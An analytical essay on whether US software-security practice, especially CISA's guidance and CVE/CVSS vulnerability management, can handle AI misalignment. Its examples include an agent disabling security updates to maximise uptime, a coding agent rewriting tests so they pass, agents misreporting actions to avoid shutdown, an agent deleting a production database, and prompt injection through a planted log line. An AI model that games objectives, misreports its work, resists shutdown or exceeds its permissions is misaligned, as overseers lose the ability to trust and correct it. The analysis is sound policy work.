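# Treating AI as software, and whether that can accommodate misalignment risk

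## Background: software security, trained models and misalignment

Software security is the practice of protecting computer programs, and the networks they run on, from people who want to misuse them. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and operators intend. The two fields had little to do with each other for a long time, but they now deal with the same systems because companies have begun to give large language models (AI systems that generate text, including commands for other programs) access to servers, email and payment systems.

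In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI is a type of software and that established software security practice applies to it. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, CISA acknowledges that AI systems may differ from older software but maintains that "fundamental security practices still apply". This position, the software view, is easy to accept when someone steals or tricks a model. It is harder to accept for misalignment, because a misaligned system pursues goals or follows dispositions that its developers and operators did not intend, and it can do harm without an attacker.

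CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, covers cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. Its role is mostly advisory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, it coordinates voluntary partnerships between government and business across 16 sectors. It can also issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, as CISA's *Resources for Lawyers* describes. A 2022 law on mandatory incident reporting is making it somewhat more of a regulator, according to Kauffman's *CIRCIA pushes CISA from partner to regulator in cybersecurity*. None of these powers covers how a private company trains a model.

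### How software security pictures a problem

People who work in security usually picture an adversary who finds a flaw in a product and uses it to break a rule about who may do what, and a vendor who then repairs the flaw. They call this rule a security policy, even if nobody has written it down. It usually protects confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (the system is there when its users need it).

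An online shop might let a customer read a stranger's invoice by changing the last digit in the web address of their own. The flaw is a missing check, and it compromises confidentiality. The fix is a line of code that compares the invoice's owner with the person requesting it. Once the shop installs the fix, that attack stops working.

Such a flaw is called a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a security policy. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a coordination centre for security flaws, gives a working definition that explicitly mentions an attacker. It describes a vulnerability as an unwanted, exploitable feature that lets an attacker do things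 they otherwise could not.

Standard software security can easily accommodate AI as long as AI is a tool that attackers use. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using language models to automate stages of their operations against government networks. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency said the new tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques or the vulnerabilities targeted. CISA therefore recommended familiar measures: patching the dangerous flaws, restricting access and dividing up the network.

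Security people also consider harm without an attacker. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, several of which cover weaknesses that someone may trigger by accident. Its *threat source* entry adds natural disasters, technical failures and human error to the things that can trigger a vulnerability. One of the glossary's definitions is broader still, covering a mistake in software that "permits or causes an unintended behavior to occur". Read literally, that would include a good deal of misalignment. Security vocabulary therefore leaves more room for harm without an attacker than the field's habits suggest, but it still assumes a weakness and something separate that triggers it.

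Around the picture the field has built a set of tools, and a handful of them need a definition.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE-2004-2761, for instance, concerns a cryptographic algorithm that became insecure because of advances in computing power. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When a widely used component turns out to have a flaw, an organisation with good SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that component.

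Memory safety guarantees that a program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. Without it, an attacker who sends a program more data than it has reserved space for may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access needed for its task. NIST's *least privilege* entry includes "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes AI agents fairly well. In red teaming, friendly attackers try to break a system as an enemy would and tell its owners what worked.

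### How a trained model differs from written code

If a programmer writes an instruction to restart a server every Sunday, someone reading the code can later find the line that causes the restart. There is no such line for a language model's behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the early stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Later, people or other programs give the model's answers a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

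Developers choose the training text and the scoring rule, but they do not write the dispositions that training produces. Suppose they reward an agent for keeping simulated servers running. An agent disposed to keep servers healthy and one disposed to keep the uptime counter high earn the same reward in every exercise where healthy servers and a high counter coincide, so the reward does not steer training toward either disposition. An engineer also cannot tell which disposition the agent has by opening the model file, because it contains no line of source code that states the goal.

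When a goal is stated in words, it is usually part of the model's input. In May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, written with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These agencies use "agent" to mean a system that combines a language model with tools, outside data, memory and planning, and is meant to work without continuous human intervention. One of their example goals is "minimise downtime for this server", an English phrase that the model has to interpret along with everything else it reads.

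An outsider who can add text to what a model reads can attempt a prompt injection, in which the model treats the outsider's text as an instruction. The agencies describe a phishing email containing a message that tells the software monitoring the inbox to download malware. Ordinary programs are vulnerable to related attacks, but their programmers can often separate commands from data cleanly, whereas a language model receives both as text.

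The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may also act differently on prompts that look identical, because the model's choices are partly random, the surrounding context differs, or the environment has changed. A good bug report lists the steps that reproduce the bug, but with an agent the same steps may produce the fault one time and not the next, which makes it hard to know whether a repair worked.

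Large hand-written programs, like trained models, often surprise their authors, and bugs that depend on timing can be very hard to reproduce. Much of any AI system is also written code, such as the program that passes requests to the model, the tools it calls and the permissions on its account. The joint guidance calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, and it advises organisations to handle AI security inside their existing frameworks. This seems clearly right for everything around the weights. However, the guidance also warns that models may develop capabilities their designers neither programmed nor anticipated, which makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment. This warning concerns the weights, where misalignment occurs.

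### Misalignment and the uptime agent

The joint guidance gives an example in which an organisation tells an AI agent to maximise the uptime of its systems. Because security updates require reboots, which count as downtime, the agent disables the updates.

The agent competently identifies what lowers its score and uses its permissions to remove the cause, which improves the uptime figure. Meanwhile, the servers fall behind on security patches for flaws that attackers can look up on a public list. No outsider has interfered with the system yet, and the software may contain no bug in the ordinary sense.

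The agencies call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. In the agencies' example, the trouble starts with an instruction that a person typed, and a better instruction might prevent it. Suppose instead that the agent had been trained on simulated servers, with a reward for every minute of uptime and no penalty for missing patches. Switching off updates would have earned more reward, and training would have strengthened whatever produced that behavior. The habit would then be in the released model's weights, and might appear under an instruction that never mentions uptime.

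The operator is partly to blame for a careless order, since "Maximise uptime, and keep security updates on" would have dealt with this case. But the amended order leaves other shortcuts open. The agent could leave updates on and postpone each one indefinitely, or move the reboot to a machine that nobody measures. People who give orders to other people rely on many shared purposes that they never spell out, and the uptime agent acted as if it had none of them. The agencies list misreading ambiguous instructions as a separate and common risk, but from the outside it can be hard to tell apart from this failure.

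Goal-directed failure is the wider term for harm that arises when a system competently pursues an unintended goal or uses unintended means, even without an attacker. Competence separates it from ordinary error. Language models, for example, often state falsehoods confidently, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute to training that favours answers resembling material people rate highly, rather than training to recognise the limits of the model's knowledge. A model that invents the version number of a patch has made an ordinary error, whereas the uptime agent's failure involved no mistake about servers.

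Deceptive behaviour makes such failures harder to catch. Here, an agent behaves deceptively when its outputs give people a false picture of what it has done or can do. The agencies give the examples of an agent that misrepresents its actions and so avoids shutdown or constraint, and one that conceals vulnerabilities it has found. They add that an agent may behave differently under evaluation. The uptime agent would be deceptive if it reported "all updates current" to an administrator who asked. None of this requires malice or an inner life. The agencies word this carefully, referring to actions that humans "would interpret as" deceptive and putting the agent's "awareness" of being tested in quotation marks.

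These terms come from AI safety research, and the security guidance uses them deliberately. The NSA's own summary of the document lists goal misalignment, specification gaming and deceptive behaviour among the risks. Yet the agencies still illustrate "behaviour risks" with an attack, in which a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent complies because its permissions allow it.

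### One disabled update, three causes

Suppose an AI agent manages a server, and an administrator finds that the server's security updates have been off for a month. There are at least three different ways this could have happened.

The code that serves the model may have a bug. For example, a programming error could make the serving program, which handles many users at once, mix up two sessions and send a command meant for a test machine to the live server. The model itself would have behaved normally. An attacker who discovered the error could use it to send commands into other people's sessions, so it is a vulnerability in the traditional sense. The CVE Program forbids its members to base their decision on whether to assign an identifier solely on the fact that the technology is AI. An engineer can find the faulty lines and correct them.

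Alternatively, an attacker may have manipulated the model by planting a sentence in a log file that the agent reads. The sentence told the agent to switch off updates, and the model treated it as an instruction. This case has an adversary and a violated policy, which are two parts of the security picture, but the flaw fits less well. It lies in how the model responds to text, so there is no faulty line of code to delete. The agencies recommend filtering and checking the model's inputs, but claim only that such controls "can partially mitigate" the common risks.

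A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, as when the agent told to maximise uptime took a harmful shortcut. This case shares only the damage with the usual picture of a security incident. NIST's "technical failure" doesn't fit it well either, because nothing failed to function. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a similar real case, in which an agent at the software company PocketOS met mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. It is hard to judge from the account whether this was a goal-directed failure or a blunder. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands, so tighter access might have prevented it either way.

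Since October 2026 US agencies have had an official term that separates what an AI system does unprompted from what it is manipulated into doing. NIST, the NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (The full term is "SI control incident" because a recent executive order has agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes harm from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model, and that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity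 incident the system is the target.

The uptime agent doesn't fit the definition neatly. Nobody told it to disable updates, so the action was uninstructed. But the definition concerns limits that an operator sets to define the task's scope or to keep humans in charge, and an organisation that never told the agent to leave updates alone would have to argue that the limit was implicit. A single event can also fall into more than one category. If an agent goes beyond its task and breaks into another company's network, its operator has a control incident and the other company has an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

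## What CISA argued in 2023

CISA set out its view of AI in two documents in 2023, three years before US agencies defined a control incident. Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, argued for this view in a blog post, which MeriTalk dates to 18 August 2023. That November, CISA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, which turned their argument into a plan of work for 2023 and 2024.

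### "Fancy data processing"

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argue that "AI is a type of software system", although discussions of it often "swirl with mysticism". In their view, it does "fancy data processing", using statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. They grant that this can make AI very powerful, especially if it automates parts of scientific work.

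They argue that AI must therefore be secure by design, CISA's principle that manufacturers build security in from the start and take responsibility for their customers' security. Customers should be able to switch on an AI product and use it safely, with little or no extra configuration or cost. Manufacturers should consider security at every stage, from the first idea for the product to the plan for retiring it.

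Lai and Spring list ten activities in which AI developers should follow standard software practices, including design, data management, testing, vulnerability management and incident management. They complain that AI engineers have avoided many of these practices and so taken on technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Their specific requests are modest. AI flaws should get CVE identifiers. SBOMs should list models and the data they depend on. Programs that open model files should be written in memory-safe languages and should guard against code hidden in the files.

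The software view is most persuasive in the request about model files. A model file looks like inert data, but some formats can include instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. Dark Reading's *Feds* reported in 2024 that attackers had placed malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company that downloads such a file has a conventional software problem, however well the model would have behaved.

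### Three claims and an order of priority

CISA argues that AI systems are software and that established security practice applies to them. It does not claim that this practice is enough to make them safe, though a reader can take "AI is software" to mean that.

CISA argued in 2023 that AI systems are software. It repeats the point in its roadmap FAQ, and in January 2024 Spring titled a slide for a NIST workshop "Generative AI is Software". The claim is hard to dispute, but not much follows from it. A spreadsheet and an aircraft's autopilot are both software, and nobody tests them in the same way. Whether a software practice works on a trained model depends on what the practice requires. Patching, for example, requires someone to be able to find the fault.

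CISA also claims that established practice applies to AI. But Lai and Spring say that managing data for AI differs in important ways from managing it for other software, that some security practices will need additions, and that the field is still working out some best practices for safety and security.

Lai and Spring never claim that the practice is enough, or that patches will align a model. They tell AI engineers to start with the practice and describe it as a foundation on which "other guardrails and safety principles depend". They acknowledge that executives, policymakers and academics are arguing about how to make AI safe and fair, and what guardrails the most powerful systems need. They leave that argument to others, but say AI software must be secure by design whatever the outcome.

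Lai and Spring put standard practices first. Once developers have adopted them, there are "remaining AI-specific assurance issues", where assurance roughly means having good grounds for confidence in a system. Lai and Spring say these issues matter mainly if the rest of the system is already secure.

Lai and Spring's main example is the adversarial input, which someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it. Such inputs can make a car behave incorrectly on the road or hide an object from security camera software. They compare this with improper input validation, a familiar weakness in which a program fails to check what it receives. They consider the two similar in concept but different in practice. For example, a date field can reject anything that isn't a date, but nobody can write an equally simple rule to reject the pixel patterns that a classifier will misclassify.

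The post also mentions attacks that extract training data from a model, and suggests that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to any model as tightly as access to its training data. So the post acknowledges problems specific to AI, but each one it describes involves an attacker.

### The case for fixing ordinary flaws first

Lai and Spring have a good reason for their order of priority. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft an adversarial input, or break into the server through an ordinary flaw and change the output there. Attackers already know how to break into servers, so they have little need for an adversarial input if the server has a flaw they are known to exploit.

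A company could spend a year training its camera software to resist doctored images without ever patching the machine it runs on. A burglar with some technical skill could then break into the machine and delete the footage, and the year's work would have done very little to protect the company.

Lai and Spring give no figures for how many AI products had ordinary flaws or how often attackers used them, so this part of the case rests on CISA's authority. It still deserves some weight from people concerned mainly with misalignment. If an intruder can replace the weights file, careful training of the original is wasted. An agent that exceeds its task can exploit the same unpatched flaws as an outsider, so fixing them removes an option for both.

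However, the argument for the order of priority assumes an attacker who picks the easiest way in, and misalignment involves no such choice. The uptime agent will take its shortcut whether the server's login page is secure or not. Misalignment may still have deserved second place in 2023 if few AI systems then had permission to do much damage, but Lai and Spring do not make that argument.

### The roadmap's plan of work

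On 16 October 2023, before publishing the roadmap, CISA (2023) and its partners widened the secure by design campaign by addressing its updated guidance to makers of AI systems and models as well as other software manufacturers. Two weeks later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Department of Homeland Security many AI tasks, several of which fell to CISA.

The roadmap followed on 14 November. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, described its aims in the agency's press release, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They were to promote uses of AI that improve cybersecurity, to protect AI systems from cyber threats, and to deter people from using AI against critical infrastructure.

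In the roadmap itself, CISA (2023) divided the work into five "lines of effort" and gave each a way of measuring success.

| Line of effort | Main work | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly within CISA | Oversight, an inventory of AI uses, checks for bias, AI tools for cyber defence | More responsible uses of AI tools in CISA's work |
| Assure AI systems | Risk assessments, guidance, vulnerability management, secure by design | Greater adherence to CISA's guidance, including on red teaming and vulnerability management |
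| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Exercises with industry, sharing information on threats | Number of publications and engagements |
| Collaborate and communicate | Joint policy and guidance with other agencies and countries | Proportion of AI guidance written with partners |
| Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruitment and training, including on law and ethics | More AI expertise among staff |

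These measures mostly track CISA's activity and whether others follow its advice. None counts attacks, flaws or failures. CISA was open about the weakness: it called the measures "notional", admitted that measuring effectiveness is harder than measuring performance, and promised more specific measures in its annual operating plans. Still, a vendor could follow every piece of the guidance, improve CISA's score, and sell the uptime agent. (An agency that counts its own publications has an uptime counter of its own.)

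The work on assuring AI systems matters most for the software view, because four of its objectives adapt existing security tools to AI.

Objective 2.3 was to find out what AI the federal government uses. CISA planned to check that the formats and programs for producing software bills of materials cover AI software. An agency can't do much about a problem in a model if it doesn't know which of its products contain that model.

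In Objective 2.4, CISA promised guidance on buying, building and running secure AI systems. It planned to add advice on using AI securely to its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of protections it recommends to every operator of critical infrastructure.

Objective 2.5 was the most ambitious. CISA planned to develop ways to harden and test AI systems, and to write guidance on security testing and red teaming, with particular attention to open-source software. It would add AI vulnerabilities and suitable results from research on attacking machine learning to the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of known flaws. It would also take an AI vulnerability through coordinated vulnerability disclosure as an "operational test". In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw, the vendor and a coordinator handle the flaw before and after it becomes public.

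Running such a test suggests that CISA wasn't certain the process would work for AI. But it hoped, among other things, that people would understand "how AI-specific vulnerabilities fit into" the existing process. This assumes that they do fit, which is much more plausible for a bug in the serving code than for a disposition in the weights.

Objective 2.6 brought AI into the Secure by Design programme, along with a research pipeline on how to support the security of AI systems. CISA described the subject of this research as security, though the research might have led to other subjects.

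### Where the uptime agent would go

At the end of the roadmap, CISA names three key categories of AI security: the use of AI for cybersecurity, the cybersecurity of systems that contain AI, and threats from adversaries who use AI. These closely match Easterly's three aims.

The uptime agent doesn't fit any of these categories. It was keeping servers running, so it wasn't a cyber defence tool, and no adversary was using it. The cybersecurity of AI systems comes closest, since the agent left its servers open to attack. But CISA describes that category as applying traditional cybersecurity principles to "protect and secure" systems that contain AI, and here the servers needed protection from the AI. CISA says that AI security includes other categories too, but none of the roadmap's objectives covers a system that misbehaves unprompted.

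The roadmap's definition of AI makes the omission easier to miss. CISA took it from a 2020 law, which describes a machine-based system that acts "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Misalignment is largely a problem of the system's behaviour diverging from those objectives. The definition of adversarial machine learning comes closer to covering this, because it refers to behaviour "unintended by the system owner or operator", but in that definition malicious actors cause the behaviour by targeting vulnerabilities.

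The roadmap's use of the word "assurance" leaves more room for misalignment risk. CISA noted that AI researchers and security people had both used the word since at least the 1980s, with different meanings. In security, assurance is a measure of confidence that a system's features and procedures enforce its security policy. In AI research, it is a process for ensuring that a system's outcomes are valid, trustworthy, ethical in context and fair, among other things. Where the roadmap says only "assurance", CISA means both.

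If the organisation had no written policy on updates, the uptime agent could pass a check of whether the system enforces the security policy, but it would struggle to pass as trustworthy. Taken literally, then, a plan to "assure AI systems" covers misalignment. However, the objectives under that heading deal almost entirely with security. An exception is objective 2.1, which is about assessing whether AI makes infrastructure more vulnerable to "critical failures" as well as to attacks.

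CISA copied its definition of red teaming from the executive order, which told testers to look for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as vulnerabilities and the risks of misuse. Under that definition, a red team could give the uptime agent a test server and watch what it did with the updates. But CISA then said that the goals of red teaming, on AI or anything else, are to identify vulnerabilities and better manage security. The exercise it described was a break-in to an organisation's network. In its FAQ, CISA said it would start by applying software testing principles to AI and add more AI-specific methods as its expertise grew.

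For the AI it used itself, CISA planned ethical and safety oversight, continuous evaluation of models, checks for bias, and remedies for people the systems harmed. These plans addressed how models behaved, but CISA asked much less about behaviour when it described what manufacturers should do.

### What CISA delivered

CISA later stamped "ARCHIVE" on every page of the roadmap, apparently around April 2025. By then the agency had produced much of what it had promised, especially guidance.

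The first large piece of this work came within two weeks, in November 2023, when CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidelines for secure AI system development. Twenty-three domestic and foreign organisations signed them, according to Spring and Stanley (2024) in *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI*. Security Magazine reported that the guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They served objective 2.4 and the promise to work with international partners.

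CISA's list of AI publications also includes joint guides on deploying AI systems securely and on using AI while managing the risks, and a post that presents AI red teaming as a form of software testing.

Progress on incident response is harder to judge. On 13 June 2024 CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. (In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined emergency.) CISA had said it would use lessons from such exercises in an AI incident response playbook, due in late 2024. Its publications include an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which guides companies on voluntarily sharing information about AI-related threats. If this is the promised playbook, its subject shifted from responding to incidents towards sharing information about them.

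CISA also tested AI as a defensive tool, in a pilot the executive order required on whether AI could help find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems. The report reached the White House on 26 July 2024. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, this completed the last of the agency's one-off tasks under the order. MeriTalk quotes CISA's finding that analysts needed "substantial" time to learn the tools, while the improvement "may be negligible". That finding applies to the tools of early 2024, and AI systems have become far better at this work since.

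The publications list has no entry for the evaluation of SBOM tools, the disclosure test or the AI entries in the National Vulnerability Database. CISA could have carried out these tasks without issuing a publication, so the list doesn't show whether it did.

### The Homeland Security guidelines of April 2024

On 29 April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. These guidelines did allow for harm without an attacker. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, CISA led the work and began from risk assessments by the agencies responsible for each of the 16 sectors.

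The guidelines divide the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. Industrial Cyber describes these failures as deficiencies in how people plan, structure or run an AI tool that lead to malfunctions affecting infrastructure. The Department of Energy had included the same kind of harm in its own assessment shortly before, calling it "unintentional failure modes". Dark Reading judged design and implementation failures far more likely than attacks to cause companies trouble.

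How much of misalignment this covers depends on the details. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions problems with supply chains and maintenance, people relying on AI too much or too little, statistical bias, and brittleness, meaning that a system handles familiar cases but fails on unusual ones. Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds inscrutability and autonomy. Autonomy is the best fit for the uptime agent, which could change a server's settings without asking anyone. Most of the other items describe systems that do their job badly. A brittle system might misread an unusual pressure in a pipe, but the uptime agent understood its servers well, so "malfunction" is an awkward word for what it did.

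The emphasis made sense for the AI these sectors used. Their agencies reported mostly predictive systems, and said operators had adopted AI mainly for functions already partly automated. The agencies expected more complex uses later. An AI that forecasts electricity demand can be wrong in many ways, but it has few opportunities to find a harmful shortcut.

The agencies recommended validating data and models, keeping humans in charge of automated processes, and setting policies for the use of AI. Human oversight could well have stopped the uptime agent if any change to the update settings had required an administrator's approval. Validation would have worked only if someone had thought to check the updates as well as the uptime figure, on which the agent did very well.

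Another problem is that the guidelines mainly address companies that run power stations, hospitals or water systems, and most of these companies don't train large models. They can restrict what an agent does on their network, but they can't change the reward that shaped it. The guidelines do ask operators to agree with their AI vendors on who handles which risks, but Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* notes that none of this is mandatory. So although the guidelines recognised more harms than the roadmap did, they could not require more of the companies that train models.

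Later in 2024 the department also made recommendations to those companies. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the department's framework, which covers each layer of the AI supply chain, including cloud providers and AI developers. The department advised developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and ensure that the models align with "human-centric values". This advice goes well beyond treating AI as "fancy data processing", although it too was only a recommendation.

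CISA's more recent statements return to the threat from adversaries. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*, acting director Nick Andersen named three areas of AI security in June 2026: securing advanced models, using AI for defence, and helping organisations understand the governance and data risks of adopting it. Misalignment might count as a governance risk, but Andersen didn't mention it.

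MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that on 26 October 2026 CISA released a strategy that gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". An all-hazards approach prepares for the loss of a service whatever the cause, such as a storm, a saboteur or a faulty program. The strategy covers infrastructure in general, so the phrase is weak evidence of a decision about AI. But a misaligned agent is a hazard with no adversary behind it, and an agency that organises its work around adversaries may find it harder to notice one, although CISA helped to define the term "control incident" that same month.

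## Vulnerability management: naming, scoring and disclosing flaws

Lai and Spring wanted AI flaws to get CVE identifiers, as flaws in other software do. Spring already knew this could be awkward. While he worked at CERT/CC, he co-wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which considers how giving machine-learning flaws these identifiers would affect vulnerability management, the routine by which security teams find, rank, announce and repair flaws.

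### How a flaw moves from discovery to repair

The routine has six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. One example is the bug that lets one user of a model server send commands into another user's session. A researcher discovers it and reports it to the vendor, whose staff take in the report and decide how urgent it is. Analysts trace the cause to a few faulty lines. If other products contain the same code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC makes sure their vendors know. The vendor then discloses the flaw, ideally with a fix ready. A numbering authority, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, assigns the CVE identifier. In the response stage, customers work out which of their machines run the affected versions and install the fix.

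Spring and colleagues observe that much of vulnerability management depends on CVE identifiers. A scanner typically reads a program's version number and looks up which CVE entries apply to it. US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where every entry must have a CVE identifier. A flaw without one is therefore easily overlooked.

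### What breaks when the flaw is in a model

Spring and colleagues tried two candidates. The first was a flaw in gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. CERT/CC had publicly warned that attackers can cause arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained with it. The second, which the team nicknamed CVE-tee, was a flaw in specific, publicly available model files for two popular object detectors, which fail to detect a person wearing a T-shirt printed with a certain pattern.

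People would look for flaws much as before, but in much greater numbers, because researchers had published over 1,900 papers on attacks on machine-learning models since 2014. But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning product would ship with open CVE entries.

Analysts would then struggle to find a cause, because nobody knew which lines of code to change or which algorithm to use instead. They would also struggle to find the affected products, because vendors rarely reveal which model or algorithm their products contain.

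Coordinated disclosure requires someone to notify, but nobody owns gradient descent. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who first described it as the vendor, but thought this was a poor fit. A model file has a clearer owner, but other people copy and adapt popular models, and no list exists of the products that contain the copies.

Customs for disclosing flaws would conflict. Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix before they publish, whereas researchers who attack machine-learning systems tend to publish without warning anyone.

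At the response stage, customers would have no patch to install. For CVE-tee, Spring and colleagues could suggest a dress code, or infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. Many organisations also have policies that require them to fix any flaw with a CVE identifier promptly. If a flaw that nobody can fix received an identifier, they would be breaching those policies until researchers found a fix.

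In the one apparent precedent, Apple accepted a CVE identifier for a flaw in its Face ID software and described the fix as improving the machine-learning models. So a vendor can name a flaw in a model and respond by retraining the model, regardless of how well the retraining works.

Spring and colleagues also read the CVE rules then in force line by line and found that the gradient descent flaw seemed to deserve an identifier. Several of them, along with several CERT/CC analysts, still felt that it belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration, which catalogues kinds of mistake rather than particular flaws. They left open whether the rules or the professionals' intuitions should change.

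Both candidates involve an attacker. The thought experiment excluded whether a system faithfully carries out a chosen policy, because people don't usually treat that as a security question. But a report about the uptime agent would face most of the same problems. The administrator's only evidence is a changed setting, which a bug or a planted sentence could explain equally well. The report could go to the company that runs the agent, the company that built it or the company that trained the model, and each could plausibly say that another was responsible.

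The case for delaying disclosure is also weaker for misalignment. Vendors ask for time because publishing a flaw alerts attackers before customers can protect themselves. A misaligned agent can do damage whether or not anyone publishes, so delay leaves customers without a warning they could act on. Some delay might still make sense if outsiders could learn to provoke the behaviour.

The paper's idea that a vulnerability depends on a system's surroundings as well as on the system does help with misalignment. Householder, one of the four authors, had argued that buildings had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities before people invented aircraft. By that reasoning, a model's tendency to take shortcuts could become a vulnerability when someone gives the model an administrator's permissions, even though its weights haven't changed.

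### Working out a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its base score covers the features of the flaw that stay the same over time and, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, assumes the reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software. (FIRST is the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS.)

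An analyst answers eight questions about the flaw. Four cover how an attacker would exploit it: where the attack can come from, how difficult it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The remaining question, scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

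For a flaw whose damage stays within the component, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these formulas:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack vector × Attack complexity × Privileges required × User interaction

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the base score.

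Suppose a flaw in a model server lets anyone on the internet take the server over with a single request and no password. CVSS assigns a fixed number to each answer:

| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for all three | 0.56 each |

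Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, or "critical". The constants don't measure anything physical. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues describe CVSS as resting on expert opinion and acknowledge that the specification does not justify some features of the equation. Still, two analysts who look at this server should give the same eight answers, and an administrator who sees 9.8 knows to deal with the flaw today.

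Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent flaw the same way. They judged that an attacker could exploit it remotely and easily, without a login or anyone's help. The damage can also spread beyond the model, since fooling it can change what a car does and, in a bad enough case, make the car crash. They arrived at a score of 10.0, even though they assumed no loss of confidentiality. They doubted that this score was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. A "reasonable worst case" means little for an algorithm that people might use for almost anything.

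### Scoring a model that games its tests

A coding agent told to make a failing test pass might sometimes rewrite the test instead of repairing the program. The user then sees the tests pass and ships broken software.

An analyst who wants to score this tendency has no attacker to describe. She might reason that customers reach the model over the network, that it does this on simple tasks, that it would do it even for someone without an account, and that nobody has to be tricked. She might then enter high damage to integrity, because the test results are now false, and none to confidentiality or availability. The score would be 7.5, which counts as high.

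Her colleague might reason that the agent acts from inside the company's systems, cheats only under conditions nobody fully understands, needs extensive permissions to edit the tests, and needs a person to set it the task. He would get 4.0, near the bottom of the medium range, for the same damage. Someone else could object that the agent had permission to edit those files, so it broke no guarantee of integrity and both the impact and the score are 0.

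All three have used the formula correctly. The questions about attack vector, privileges and user interaction are about an attacker, so they have no correct answer when there isn't one. The formula also omits how often the agent cheats, which is probably what a customer would most like to know.

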